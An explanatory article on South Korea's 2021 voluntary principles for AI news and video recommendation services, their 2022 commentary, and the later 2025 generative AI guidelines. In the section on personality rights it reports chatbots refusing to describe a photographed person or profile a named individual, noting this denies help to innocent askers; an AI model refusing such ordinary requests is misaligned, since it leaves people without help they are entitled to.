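# South Korea's 2021 Principles for Protecting Users of AI-Based Media Recommendation Services

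## How the principles came about and what legal force they have

The Basic Principles for User Protection in AI-based Media Recommendation Services are a voluntary South Korean code for companies whose software selects which news, videos and other media a person sees. The Korea Communications Commission (KCC), then the country's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, announced the code in June 2021. The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a research institute for information and communications policy, worked with the KCC on the code. It has three core principles (transparency, fairness and accountability) and five implementation principles, which cover practices such as giving users information and letting them choose. The code is not law and sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

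### How a recommendation service ranks content

A recommendation service selects a short ordered list from far more material than anyone could look through. Its software estimates how much a particular person will want each item and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. The first automated news recommenders were not personalized. *AI 자동 뉴스 추천 서비스 사용자가 인지하는 정보 편향성에 대한 연구* (Park and Chai, 2024), a study of the bias that users perceive in AI news recommendation, describes early systems that ranked stories by page views or editors' choices, so everyone got much the same list.

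Personal ranking needs data about which stories a reader clicked, read, liked or shared. There are two classic ways to use it. Content-based filtering looks for articles similar to those she opened before, so a reader of baseball reports gets more baseball. Collaborative filtering compares her with other readers. If people with a similar history also opened a story about house prices, the software will offer it to her, even though she has never read about housing. Many systems combine the two. Park and Chai point out that both methods often assume a fixed stock of users and articles, which suits news badly because new stories arrive all day. Newer systems therefore also use the time, the reader's location and other circumstances. They keep learning from her response to each list, though they learn much less about the stories they never showed her.

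According to Park and Chai, the Korean portal Naver has relied since 2019 on a system named AiRS (AI Recommender System) to both recommend and edit news. Tens of thousands of articles come in each day, and such a system is meant to predict from a user's habits which ones she will like or need, and to arrange them accordingly. It therefore calculates the prominence of articles separately for each reader, whereas an editor might once have decided it for all readers.

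One worry is the filter bubble, in which a reader sees more and more of what she already prefers because her past clicks determine future lists. A related worry is the echo chamber, in which like-minded people confirm one another's opinions and other views drop out. Park and Chai take both ideas from earlier research, so their discussion gives a reason for concern but does not show that AiRS has narrowed anyone's reading. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Algorithm Transparently Disclosed... Kakao Publishes 'Tech Ethics'* reports that Naver's rival Kakao added a recommendation algorithm that responds to users in real time to Daum News in June 2015. Kakao says the diversity of the news reaching users then increased, though this is the company's account of its own product. The two accounts may not conflict, because the range of stories can grow across all readers while each reader's own list narrows.

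Bias in the data is a different problem, and it can arise even if nobody intends it. Park and Chai illustrate it with Amazon's experimental use of AI in hiring. More than 70 per cent of the data behind the program concerned male employees, and the program treated traits common among men as signs of a good candidate. A news recommender that learns from lopsided data can similarly overrepresent some subjects or viewpoints. If a reader's list favours one political party for a week, she cannot tell from the list alone whether the cause is skewed training data, her own earlier clicks, or the popularity of those stories at the time.

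Korean lawyers were also thinking about users' choice. In *온라인 플랫폼 이용자 보호를 위한 규제 방식에 대한 연구*, a law-review article on how to regulate platforms to protect their users, Seon (선, 2021) starts from the fact that people mostly see what a platform shows them. If the platform blocks or demotes a supplier, its users lose that option without knowing they had it. One case in the article is a shopping platform that adjusted its algorithm to rank its own products above those of other sellers. Seon also discusses a possible right to "algorithmic self-determination", which would let people decide whether an algorithm acts on them, and to what extent. Seon considers more research necessary on whether the Korean constitution supports such a right. The article came out in August 2021, two months after the KCC's announcement, so it is evidence of the legal debate around the principles and not one of their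 sources.

### The regulator and the 2019 principles

The KCC's founding act put it under the President and gave it the tasks of regulating broadcasting and communications and protecting users, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation. The task of protecting users matters here because news portals and video sites are not broadcasters in the ordinary sense. They came within the KCC's field as online platforms, which Seon explains count as "value-added" telecommunications services under the Telecommunications Business Act and have lighter duties than the companies that run the networks.

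The KCC did have some binding powers over such companies. Every year it evaluates how well telecommunications businesses protect their users, and The Asia Business Daily's *KCC Evaluates User Protection on YouTube, Facebook, and KakaoTalk* reports that those three platforms joined the full evaluation after a pilot the year before. The criteria come from the Telecommunications Business Act and include a company's internal management of user protection, its efforts to prevent harm and its handling of complaints. These criteria concern customer care in general, so a platform could do well on all of them without telling its users anything about how it ranks the news.

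The KCC's first attempt at AI standards covered much more than recommendation. On 11 November 2019, it and KISDI announced principles for a user-centred "intelligent information society", according to the law firm Shin & Kim's client note *방송통신위원회 인공지능 윤리 원칙 발표* (2019). The principles were meant for government, companies and users. Their seven headings were human-centred service, transparency and explainability, responsibility, safety, non-discrimination, participation, and privacy and data governance.

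Most of the text under these headings is general. It says, for instance, that all members of society share responsibility for the proper working of AI services and should try to reduce discriminatory elements at every stage of an algorithm's development and use. Providers and users should make their own arrangements to prepare for possible harm. Public bodies should keep a regular channel open for both to comment on policy.

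The heading on transparency is more exact and comes closest to the later code. In the summary by Shin & Kim (2019), a provider whose service materially affects users should prepare information they can understand, but only so far as this does not harm the company's legitimate interests. If a service has damaged a user's basic rights, the provider should be able to explain the main factors behind its prediction, recommendation or decision. Recommendation was therefore already covered in 2019, but a reader who merely wondered why a certain story was at the top of her screen would have got little from it, because the fuller explanation was due only after serious harm.

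Shin & Kim nevertheless advised companies to take the principles seriously, because they thought the KCC would probably base later regulation on them. The KCC planned to present the principles at an international conference that December and to keep revising them as it heard from users, companies and experts.

### From algorithm transparency to user protection

Thirteen months later the KCC turned to recommendation services specifically, announcing on 14 December 2020 that it would write "Basic Principles for Enhancing Transparency in AI Algorithm Recommendation Services". According to Koo's article in the newspaper Asia Economy, *KCC to Establish Principles for AI Algorithm Transparency*, the KCC was responding to a run of reports about algorithms that discriminated against Black people and women or produced biased data. These complaints about discrimination are familiar from the international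 debate, but they have no special connection with news or video and do not include the filter bubble.

Koo also connects the plan with two laws then under discussion abroad, the European Union's Digital Services Act and a proposed law on algorithmic accountability. The European Commission formally proposed the Digital Services Act on 15 December 2020, the day after the KCC's announcement. According to Seon, the proposal would require platforms with automated recommenders to state in their terms of use the system's main parameters and any options users have to change them. The KCC was addressing much the same problem, but it planned from the start to make its principles voluntary, citing the pace of technical change in recommendation services and changes in the internet ecosystem.

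Under a short timetable, a council of experts from universities, research institutes and the legal profession would study Korean and foreign cases and prepare a draft. The KCC would then discuss it with civic groups, industry and academics, and publish the final version in May 2021.

AI ethics became more prominent in Korea while the council worked. Iruda, a Korean chatbot, caused a scandal in January 2021 over offensive remarks about minorities and its makers' use of private conversations. A group of ministries listed Iruda first among their examples of unexpected social problems in a draft strategy for trustworthy AI dated 13 May 2021, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (관계부처 합동, 2021). Their other examples were a deepfake of Barack Obama and a "psychopath" AI from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both from 2018. None of the three is a recommendation service. The KCC had announced its plan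 before the Iruda scandal, so the scandal cannot be why the project began, but it probably made officials and companies more attentive by the time there was a draft to discuss.

The KCC and KISDI scheduled a public forum on that draft for 20 May 2021 at a Seoul hotel, with a live broadcast on YouTube because of the pandemic. Cha, in *KCC to Hold Forum on User Protection Principles for AI Recommendation Services*, gives the programme as the organisers announced it two days earlier. Lee Won-woo, a professor at Seoul National University, was to moderate. The other names were:

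- a researcher from the National Assembly's research service;
- professors from Hanyang University and KAIST, a science and technology university;
- a director of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, the trade body for internet companies;
- a policy manager from the telecommunications company KT;
- a lawyer from the firm Bae, Kim & Lee;
- the secretaries general of two civic and consumer organisations.

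Neither Naver nor Kakao had its own speaker on this list, so the trade association came closest to representing the portals. Industry also had other ways to contribute. In December the KCC had described a council of academics, researchers and lawyers, but by May, according to Cha, the council also included people from industry, and the KCC had separately collected opinions from the businesses concerned.

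By then the draft had also been renamed "Basic Principles for Protecting Users of AI-Based Recommendation Services", which dropped the word "transparency". The final version added "media", which fitted the draft's scope, since Cha describes the draft as a code for providers in the media sector. Neither Koo nor Cha gives a reason for the new title, but it describes the contents better, since transparency was kept as one of three core principles, alongside fairness and accountability. It also matches the task of protecting users in the KCC's founding act, though that may be a coincidence.

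The KCC announced the finished principles in June 2021, a month later than it had planned.

### A recommendation without a penalty

On 28 April 2022 the KCC and KISDI released a commentary on the principles that explains the purpose and main content of each item and gives examples from Korean and foreign laws, guidelines and policies. The KCC intended to post it on its website, send it to the businesses concerned and recommend that they comply voluntarily, as Cha reports in *KCC Publishes Guidebook on User Protection Principles for AI-Based Media Recommendations*. The principles were therefore a form of self-regulation in which the regulator wrote the standard and each company decided whether to apply it.

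This does not make them purely private. Seon classes guidelines from a public authority as direct regulation, like statutes, because in both cases the authority sets requirements and asks companies to meet them. Seon doubts that direct regulation works well for platforms and would prefer governance through continuing discussion with the people affected. The KCC's procedure partly did this by having businesses and consumer groups comment on a draft, but the KCC had decided the subject, form and timetable before most of them were involved.

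Companies also had practical reasons to take the principles seriously. The same regulator evaluated their user protection every year under a binding statute. It was also seeking stronger powers, and its work plan for 2022 gave a central place to a new Online Platform User Protection Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Era of OTT and Online Platforms*. Platforms could reasonably treat the 2021 principles as a preview of later law, much as Shin & Kim had advised in 2019. This put some pressure on companies, but one that expected no further action from the regulator could leave its service unchanged.

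The KCC promised to follow the commentary with implementation guidelines before the end of 2022, giving specific measures, worked cases and points of caution for the five implementation principles. These would have been more useful to an engineer or a compliance officer than another explanation of the principles. It is unclear whether they were ever published. In May 2023, a private self-regulatory organisation for platforms published a document on a similar subject. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Kakao Must Transparently Disclose Search and Recommendation Criteria* says that under its principles, search companies disclose the main variables behind their search rankings and their criteria for recommendations, in places that users can easily find. These principles were also voluntary, despite the "must" in the headline. The document's title, "Self-Regulatory Principles for Enhancing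 Transparency of Search and Recommendation Services", brought back the word that the KCC had dropped two years before.

The Broadcasting Media Communications Commission has since succeeded the KCC. Its chair, Kim Jong-cheol, marked his first 100 days in office at the end of March 2026, so he took up the post in December 2025. He promised a more active and systematic response to algorithmic bias, filter bubbles and other online harms, according to MLex's *South Korea's KMCC chair outlines user protection, platform accountability agenda* (2026). KISDI has continued to work with the regulator. Digital Today's *bamituui publishes first telecommunications law interpretation guide for ai service providers* ("bamituui" is a romanised short form of the new commission's Korean name) covers a guide to how existing telecommunications law may apply to AI services. The guide's research team assumed that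 this may depend on how people use a given service.

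## What the principles ask of platforms

The three core principles in the KCC's 2021 document are transparency, fairness and accountability. Its five implementation principles ask platforms to disclose information to users, guarantee users' right to choose, carry out self-verification, handle complaints and disputes, and make internal rules.

The KCC and KISDI explained these items in a commentary in April 2022, which three accounts describe. Cha's news report lists the commentary's headings. *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a guide to data rules by the law firm Baker McKenzie, adds some detail on disclosure, choice and verification. Kim Hyun-kyung, a professor of IT policy who opposes most transparency duties for private companies, discusses transparency and trade secrets in The Asia Business Daily's *The Dilemma of 'Search Result Transparency' in Private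 Platforms*.

### Which services the code covers

According to Cha, the KCC wanted to strengthen users' rights in commercial AI recommendation services on digital media platforms. News portals, video-sharing apps and film-streaming services fit this description. A shopping site probably does not, although Seong-Yeop Lee notes in *The Legitimacy of Regulatory Logic for AI Algorithms* that the same technology recommends news, films and products. A front page that editors arrange by hand also seems to fall outside the code, because AI does not select its content.

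It is less clear whether the principles cover search. Cha and Baker McKenzie write only of recommendations, but Kim applies the commentary to search results, reasoning that most commercial search on platforms now relies on AI to select what a user sees. The two are hard to separate on a video app, where a search for "guitar lesson" returns a ranked list that is partly a recommendation if the user's viewing history affects the order. The industry's own principles of May 2023 avoid the problem because their title names both search and recommendation.

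It is also unclear how much the code offers people who make videos or write articles. Seon treats how far a platform's duties as an intermediary should extend as an open question. A musician whose clips drop down the ranking has as much reason to care about fairness as a viewer does, but the practices on disclosure and choice are for users, and the accounts of the commentary do not extend them to creators.

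### The three core principles

Transparency is the most clearly defined principle. According to Kim, it means that providers disclose information about how they arrive at their results and faithfully explain the process when a user asks.

The KCC's stated reason for the draft is the best guide to what the principles mean by fairness. It said it wanted to protect users from discrimination, bias and unfairness as recommendation algorithms gained social influence. In a column about proposed algorithm laws, not the KCC's code, Lee distinguishes intentional bias, where designers build in their own preferences or an operator changes the results under outside pressure, from unintentional bias, which comes from lopsided training data, as in Amazon's hiring program.

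A provider can try to correct unintentional bias, but Lee warns that the correction may start another argument about fairness. If most readers of a news portal click on stories favourable to one political party, a ranking based on clicks will give that party more space. If the portal then gives the parties equal space, some readers will object that it has overridden their preferences. Lee doubts that everyone in a society could agree on one standard of fairness, and the accounts of the commentary do not report such a standard. A company that adopts the principles still has to decide what it means by fair.

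All three accounts mention accountability but don't define it. The word usually means that someone has to answer for a result, and self-verification, complaint handling and internal rules all serve that purpose.

User choice is one of the five practices for protecting users, not a fourth core principle, so it does not replace the values it serves. An app that ranked clips in a discriminatory way would still fall short on fairness even if every viewer could turn the ranking off. Many viewers never open the settings, and those who do may not know anything is wrong.

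### The five practices

Under the disclosure practice, a provider gives out two kinds of information. The general kind goes to everyone, whether or not they request it. Baker McKenzie reports that it should include the key behavioural data behind the recommendations, meaning records of what people do on the service. For a video app, these might be the clips a person opened, how long she watched each one, and what she searched for. A notice that only promised to "use your activity to improve your experience" would hardly meet this standard. But a list of the data does not show how much each item affects the recommendations, and the provider decides which data are "key".

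The other kind is an explanation that a user can request. The 2019 principles reserved this for people whose basic rights a service had damaged. Kim mentions no such condition in the commentary, so apparently any user can ask. The commentary is less clear about how specific the explanation must be. Kim writes of "the process leading to the search results", which a company could explain with either the general description it gives everyone or the reasons it showed that user a particular clip.

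Even a specific answer can mislead if it leaves out the main cause. A label reading "because you watched a cooking video" may be true, but the main cause may be that the company is promoting a new series. The word "faithfully" in Kim's description suggests that such an answer would not be good enough.

On choice, the commentary calls for "reasonable control over recommendations within economic constraints", in Baker McKenzie's words. The firm names no particular setting that a user must be able to change or refuse, so most of the design is up to the provider. It could let people:

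- hide a single item or a whole topic;
- delete entries from their history;
- stop the software from using one type of data, such as searches;
- switch off personal ranking and see the same popular items as everyone else.

Hiding one clip costs the company little but does little to stop similar ones from appearing. An off switch gives users more control, but the company loses advertising income if people then watch less. Which controls a platform could refuse depends on what "economic constraints" means. If the term covers only the expense of building and running a control, a large platform could afford nearly all of these options. If it also covers lost income, the platform could refuse the controls that would change its service most. The first reading protects users better, but Baker McKenzie's summary does not rule out the second.

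Self-verification means that providers check their own services. They have the data and the engineers to do this, and they can repeat a test whenever they change the software. Lee doubts the value of verifying an algorithm at one moment when companies alter it so often, but this objection applies less to internal checks than to occasional outside audits.

The drawback is that the company judges itself. Lee argues that companies have no incentive to build in bias, because a biased algorithm would make users less satisfied. This is plausible for accidental bias, which a company would usually want to remove. The argument is weaker when users cannot notice the bias, as when a platform quietly ranks its own programmes above a rival's. The people who ordered such a ranking are also unlikely to report it in a self-check. Neither Cha nor Baker McKenzie mentions an outside reviewer or a duty to publish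 the results, so users may have no way to know whether a check took place.

Complaint handling lets users object after they have received a recommendation. The provider receives the complaint and tries to settle any dispute that follows. The KCC's annual evaluation already covered complaints in general, but a complaint about ranking needs a different kind of answer from one about a bill. Staff can check a bill against a price list, but to answer a user who says an app keeps pushing gambling videos at her, they need access to the records behind her recommendations and someone who can interpret them.

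Of the five practices, internal rules are the least visible to users. The provider writes down how it will carry out the other four, and users benefit only if staff follow the rules. The rules can specify who approves changes to the ranking, which tests a release requires and who answers requests for an explanation. The accounts of the commentary include no required contents for the rules and no deadlines for replies. The implementation guidelines that the KCC promised for later in 2022 were the natural place for both.

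### An illustration: a viewer and an unwanted clip

A hypothetical case shows how the five practices work together. One night, a viewer who cannot sleep watches four clips about insomnia on a video app. For the next two weeks, the app keeps recommending clips about herbal sleep remedies. She wants to know why one of them appeared and how to stop the rest.

She begins with the app's information page, where she reads that the company uses the clips people open, how long they spend on each and what they search for. She can guess that the four clips are responsible but cannot be sure, so she asks for an explanation. The company answers that she watched all four to the end, and that people who did the same often went on to watch the remedy clip. The company therefore used collaborative filtering to recommend the clip to her. It does not tell her how much weight it gives to finishing a clip, but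 she can understand what happened without that figure.

Next she uses the controls. If she hides the remedy clip, only that clip disappears, because the four insomnia clips are still in her history. If she deletes those four, the app loses its main evidence that she wants remedies. She could also turn off personal ranking, but she would lose the recommendations she likes and could still see a remedy clip if it were popular with everyone. She decides to delete the four clips. She would have preferred a slider that halved all health content, but the company has decided that it would cost too much to build.

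A few days later, the sleep remedies reappeared in the viewer's recommendations. The delete button had removed the clips from her history but not her search for "how to fall asleep". Good self-verification would have caught this. Before releasing the button, engineers could have set up test accounts, watched clips on one subject, deleted them and counted how many related clips still appeared. If they had included a search in the test, they would have found the fault. The viewer would not have seen this testing, but the button would have worked as promised.

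The company did not run that test, so she complains. An employee finds the search in her records, removes it and tells her so. If the company has good internal rules, the employee also reports the fault to the engineers, who repair the button for everyone. Otherwise, each viewer has to discover the same problem and complain separately.

A less willing company could go through the same five steps and help her much less. It could answer her request with a link to the information page, offer only the control that hides single clips, and close her complaint with a standard apology. It could then point to something it had done under every heading. Whether this would count as compliance depends on the meaning of words such as "reasonable" and "faithfully". The company is the first to interpret them, and because the code is voluntary, its interpretation is often final.

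### Disclosure, trade secrets and manipulation

The viewer in the illustration wanted an explanation for herself. Other people demand disclosure so that they can also judge whether a ranking is fair to everyone. Lee traces the Korean debate to political suspicion of the algorithms that recommend news on portals. Platforms are private companies, but as their influence has grown, people have begun to expect the kind of openness they expect from a government.

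Platforms have a commercial reason to resist disclosure. Lee observes that most corporate algorithms qualify as trade secrets, which the law protects to encourage companies to invest in research. A rival that obtained a complete ranking formula could copy years of work. Kim adds that the people asking for the information may be competitors, because a platform's business partners sometimes compete with it.

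The KCC and KISDI answered this objection directly. According to Kim, the commentary classes algorithms themselves as trade secrets that companies need not disclose. Read with Baker McKenzie's summary, this sets a fairly clear boundary. The provider discloses the main kinds of behavioural data and explains how they lead to a result, but can keep the code secret. The exact weights presumably stay secret too, although neither summary mentions them. Lee independently reaches a similar position, suggesting that the most feasible course is for companies to explain an algorithm's operating principles to users and partners. Such an explanation also stays accurate longer than a published formula, since viewing time may affect the ranking for years even if engineers adjust the weights every week.

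Kim is not satisfied with this compromise and thinks the demand for transparency is misplaced from the start. In Kim's view, citizens can require transparency of the state, as they do under the American Freedom of Information Act of 1966 and a Korean disclosure law in force since 1998. Private companies have to disclose information only in exceptional cases that closely concern people's lives, bodies or property, such as reports to investors and the ingredient lists on medicines and cosmetics. Kim does not think that how a platform orders its search results is one of these cases.

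The examples support Kim's point about justification better than they support the worry about secrecy. A cosmetics company lists its ingredients on the box but keeps its manufacturing method secret, much like the commentary's distinction between data and algorithm. Kim could reply that a face cream can burn someone's skin, unlike a list of videos. But the argument is strongest against requiring disclosure by law, and the KCC was only recommending it. Kim objects to that too, but a regulator surely needs a weaker reason to recommend something than to require it.

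Kim also doubts that the commentary changes much, because Naver, Kakao, Google and Netflix already publish detailed information about the basis of their search results. If so, the code's general disclosure adds little for those four companies. The code could still matter for smaller services, and for users who request an explanation, which a public information page does not replace.

Manipulation is a separate problem that keeping the code secret only partly solves. Suppose a video app announces that its ranking depends heavily on whether people finish a clip. Uploaders may respond by promising an answer in the title and withholding it until the last few seconds. They can do this without the formula, using the same plain explanation that helps ordinary viewers. A more exact explanation would be more useful to both viewers and uploaders.

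Kim's account of the commentary does not mention this risk. The industry's principles of May 2023 come closer to addressing it. According to The Asia Business Daily, they excuse search companies from disclosure that would infringe their business secrets or lead to third parties harming users. The second exception would fit a case where fraudsters could use the information to push a scam to the top of the list, but it would be harder to invoke against uploaders who merely waste people's time.

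The compromise on secrecy also limits what users can learn about fairness. A viewer who knows that her history affects what she is shown can understand her own recommendations, but she cannot tell whether the app treats one party's videos worse than another's. That requires comparing results across many users and videos. Of the five practices, self-verification, in which the platform does the checking, is best suited to this comparison.

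## What the 2025 generative AI guidelines kept and changed

A recommendation service chooses among existing articles and videos, while generative AI creates new text or pictures in response to a user's request, or prompt. On 28 February 2025 the KCC adopted its Guidelines for User Protection of Generative AI Services, which took effect a month later. They are voluntary, like the 2021 principles, and come with about fifty pages of examples from existing services.

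### Whom the guidelines cover

The guidelines apply to developers and service providers. A developer builds a foundation model, a large general model on which other companies can base products, and puts it on the market. A service provider uses such a model to offer people a tool, such as a chatbot. The accounts of the 2021 principles do not make this distinction. The distinction matters because a company that runs a chatbot may have had no say in how another company trained the model.

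Only three of the seventeen measures in the guidelines mention developers, and two of those also cover service providers. A start-up that builds on someone else's model therefore has more to do, at least on paper, than the model's maker. A developer that also runs its own chatbot presumably has to follow both sets of measures.

The KCC's definition of users includes people who only pass on or consume generated content, so someone who has never used a chatbot counts as a user if she watches a generated video.

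Four basic principles set the direction. Services should protect human dignity and rights and remain under appropriate human control. Providers should explain in plain terms how a service works and how it affects users. It should run safely and resist malicious use, and it should not produce discriminatory or unfair results. The KCC then gives six methods for putting these into practice:

- protecting users' personality rights;
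- informing users about how the service reaches its results;
- respecting diversity;
- managing the data that users put in;
- taking responsibility for problems with generated content;
- keeping harmful content from spreading.

For each method the KCC explains the problem, lists measures and describes what companies already do. It had promised similar worked cases for the 2021 principles, but this time it published them together with the rules. Under many of the measures a company is asked only to "make efforts", and the KCC presents the examples as things a company may do.

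The 2025 guidelines have a firmer review clause, which requires the KCC to check every two years whether the guidelines are still suitable. The first review is due by 28 March 2027. This duty presumably passed to the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission when it replaced the KCC.

### The five practices in a new setting

Each of the five practices that Cha lists for 2021 has a counterpart in the 2025 guidelines.

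| Practice | 2021 principles | 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The main behavioural data behind recommendations, and an explanation on request | A notice that output is AI-generated, and basic information on how the service produced it |
| Choice | Reasonable control over recommendations | Consent to, or refusal of, the use of one's inputs and outputs for training |
| Self-verification | Providers check their own services | Bias tests before launch, given as an example |
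| Complaints | Providers handle complaints and disputes | A simple way to report biased output, and a procedure for dealing with reports |
| Internal rules | Providers write their own rules | Company standards on bias and diversity, and a person or team in charge of user data |

A provider can choose how to tell users that output is AI-generated, though Korean law has since required labelling. The KCC's examples include visible marks on pictures, watermarks that only a special tool can detect, and notices beside a chat. To explain how the service works, a provider can link to sources or name the model it uses. The KCC acknowledges that most providers do not name the model on their sites, perhaps because models change too often.

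The 2025 guidelines include explanation on request, a main part of disclosure in the 2021 principles, as only one of their examples. In one case, the user asks the chatbot for the explanation. The chatbot's answer is itself generated text, so it can be wrong about how the chatbot works.

Providers have to give this information only to the extent that doing so does not harm the legitimate interests of the businesses involved. This exception is broader than the one in the 2022 commentary, which protects algorithms as trade secrets. For example, a company might count the cost of preparing explanations among its interests, even though that cost would be hard to describe as a trade secret.

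The 2025 guidelines changed user choice more than disclosure. In 2021, choice meant some control over what users saw next, whereas in 2025 it concerns what the company later does with users' words. Refusing to let the company train on a conversation may not change the answers a user gets.

The companies in the examples also differ widely in how easy they make it to refuse. One asks users to decide at sign-up, while another collects the data by default and leaves users to find the setting that stops it. The KCC remarks that services have no standard name or place for this setting, which makes it harder to use. The KCC's examples even include companies that only notify users, where the law allows this, reasoning that users can then withhold sensitive information or leave. Notification alone falls short of the measure these examples are supposed to illustrate, which calls for a procedure to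 consent or refuse.

The most detailed example of self-verification comes from a chatbot company that took 10,000 random replies at each of four stages, from a closed trial to the official release. Several reviewers assessed each reply in its context and judged between 99.56 and 99.85 per cent safe, depending on the stage. The official release had the lowest score, equivalent to 44 unsafe replies in the sample. Outsiders can examine a published result like this, which the accounts of the 2021 principles did not require. But the company itself set the target of 99 per cent and defined "safe". The KCC presents the result as evidence of bias testing, yet the score covers risky replies of every kind and does not show how many were biased.

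For complaints, the KCC suggests a prominent report button and a ready-made form. Outside the company, users can report harm from AI services on a page the KCC opened on the Online Damage 365 Center's website, according to the Asia Business Daily's *If You Discover Hate or Discrimination AI Content*.

### One answer instead of a list

The KCC argues that diversity matters in generative AI because it usually returns a single piece of content, whereas search engine users can open several results and combine the information themselves. A biased answer, the KCC says, can strengthen a reader's prejudices about a race, sex or class and lead to unfair treatment. Groups that are scarce in the training data may also get poorer results. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025), an English summary, lists these provisions under "non-discrimination requirement", which makes them sound more binding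 than they are.

The contrast between a list and a generated answer is useful because users can at least see from a list that there are alternatives. Someone searching for advice on whether to rent or buy a flat may see a bank's page next to one from a tenants' group, and can allow for the interests of each. A generated answer may blend the two or leave one out, and the user cannot tell which.

The difference is easy to overstate, though, because a personalized list can also leave out one side of an argument, and a chatbot user can ask for the opposing view if she realizes there is one. Some services attach links to their answers. One in the KCC's appendix colours a passage green if a search finds supporting material and orange if it does not. These features help users check facts but do not necessarily show them a wider range of opinion.

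The KCC asks developers and providers to reduce bias as far as technically feasible and to adopt their own standards for diversity. Providers should also filter out discriminatory uses. The KCC suggests that companies could warn users that their own prompts may lead the service to show them only content of a certain leaning, a concern similar to the older one about filter bubbles.

In the appendix, however, the KCC rewords this as a notice of limits on what people can enter and generate. Most of the cases under it are filters against hateful, sexual or violent material. These filters may be useful, but they don't help a reader who keeps getting one side of a debate about taxes.

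### Personality rights, users and harmful content

Personality rights protect a person's reputation, privacy and likeness. They need more attention with generative AI because a chatbot can write a defamatory article, not just spread one as a recommender does. The KCC foresees cases in which nobody can identify the person responsible, and in which it is hard to blame a company that never meant its system to defame anyone. The false claim may then enter another model's training data and reappear in its output. The KCC therefore prefers prevention, and says developers should try to build systems that detect such content and providers should plan for monitoring and user reports.

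In the examples, one service refuses to describe a photograph of a person because doing so might infringe that person's rights. Another declines to write a short profile of a named individual because it treats the request as political. Both refusals prevent some harm, but they also deny help to people with innocent reasons for asking.

The 2025 guidelines also give users responsibilities. Accounts of the 2021 principles describe users as people to protect, but under the 2025 guidelines users may also cause harm. Providers should therefore define what they and their users are each responsible for, and make this clear to users. The KCC cites a New York lawyer who, misled by a chatbot, misled a federal court in 2023 by submitting a document that cited six cases the chatbot had invented.

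The guidelines do not settle how far this shifts the burden onto users. Under one clause in the sample terms of service, the member bears sole responsibility for using AI results, and a company could copy that clause and claim to be following the guidelines. Yet in explaining its measures against harmful content, the KCC writes that users cannot be the only ones held responsible, because businesses understand the technology far better.

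The last method deals with content after someone has made it. Providers should advise users not to create or share inappropriate material and should try to keep harmful content from reaching young people. They should also review prompts and outputs against moral and ethical standards, which the KCC does not define. Reviewing prompts can mean that employees read private conversations, as one company acknowledges in its privacy notice in the appendix. The KCC also wants providers to handle user data with strict care, but gives little guidance on how to reconcile this with reviewing prompts.

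### Were the 2021 principles a precursor?

The KCC said it based the 2025 guidelines on its 2019 principles, rather than those of 2021. It also listed as references the national AI ethics standards of 2020 and recommendations on AI by UNESCO and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The 2021 principles can still be read as a first version of the guidelines, because the same regulator and research institute worked on both documents and all five practices carried over in some form.

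The guidelines never mention the 2021 principles, even in the closing pages, which list the research group and the subjects of its six meetings between February and October 2024. At the second meeting, the group reviewed existing Korean guidelines on generative AI services, a category that does not include the 2021 principles. The Asia Business Daily's *KCC Announces 'Generative AI User Protection Guidelines'* does not mention the principles either. It reports that the team studied past cases of harm from generative AI and the protections that major services already offered.

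Some of the wording also appears to come from the 2019 principles. The first basic principle, on dignity, freedom and rights, closely follows the heading on human-centred service in Shin & Kim's Korean summary of those principles. That summary also includes the limit on disclosure for the sake of legitimate interests, in almost the same words. The method on diversity takes its name from one of the requirements in the 2020 standards.

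Still, the KCC's silence about the 2021 principles is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2025 guidelines also leave out a more recent KCC code. In November 2023 the KCC issued six voluntary principles for the metaverse (shared virtual worlds where people act through avatars). The law firm Hwawoo (2023), in *방통위, 메타버스 이용자 기본원칙 발표*, lists them as community values, user participation, resolving conflicts between users, fair economic activity, control over data, and sustainable development.

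Several of the suggested practices resemble those of 2021. Platforms should explain how they collect data and restrict content, provide ways to report abuse and appeal penalties, and let users manage their personal and behavioural data. They should also explain how they share revenue, which would interest creators who sell there. Accounts of the 2021 commentary mention no comparable practice for creators. The metaverse principles thus continue the KCC's habit of writing a separate voluntary code for each new kind of service, apparently without always citing the earlier ones.

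Of the ideas in the 2025 guidelines, user choice is the most likely to have come from the 2021 principles. It was not among the seven headings of 2019, but it is one of the five practices of 2021 and comes up again in 2023, when the KCC wanted users to have some choice over how others communicate with them. But the choice in the 2025 guidelines is about training data, and the KCC links it to the consent that companies already seek for collecting personal information. The drafters could therefore have taken it from privacy law rather than from the 2021 principles.

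Bias tests, report buttons and internal standards are even weaker evidence of borrowing, since the research group could find them at the companies it studied. Members of the group may well have known the 2021 principles. The Korea Internet Corporations Association had a speaker at the 2021 forum and a seat in the group, but this shows only that some of the same organisations took part. The 2021 principles are a precursor in the sense that they are an earlier KCC code on a related subject, but documents support direct descent only from the 2019 principles.

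### The national principles of 2020 and 2026

The Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) and KISDI also presented national AI ethics standards on 23 December 2020, nine days after the KCC announced its plan for recommendation services. The standards had three basic principles (human dignity, the public good and the proper purpose of technology) and ten requirements, from human rights to transparency. The ministry called them a moral and voluntary norm and hoped they would lead to more detailed standards for particular fields.

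The government replaced them in August 2026 with the *Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles*, which a group of ministries, 관계부처 합동 (2026), issued under Article 27 of the country's AI Basic Act. The principles now have a statutory basis but are still not binding. "Sustainability" replaces the proper purpose of technology as one of the three values, and seven principles replace the ten requirements. Reliability is a separate principle, and the section on human-centredness warns against depending too much on AI. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* attributes the revision to the spread of generative AI and new concerns such as the surveillance of workers and the use of AI in hiring. The ministry and KISDI collected 153 opinions on the revision.

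The idea that users share responsibility with developers, which Money Today headlined as a change, is only partly new. The 2020 standards already addressed users and called for a clear division of responsibility among designers, providers and users. The 2026 text is much more specific and assigns separate roles to suppliers, users, and government and society under each principle. It also covers people whom AI affects even if they do not use it, and says that those with more resources and influence should accept more responsibility.

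Some of this applies directly to recommendation. The 2026 definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations. Suppliers should not distort information or options to steer people towards a decision, and users should keep in mind that AI may give them results that reflect their own preferences. The 2025 guidelines barely cover either point.

The ministries intend the new principles to be the basis for ethics standards and guidelines in every field. The KCC's 2025 guidelines still refer to the 2020 standards, and the review due by March 2027 is the obvious time to update that reference.

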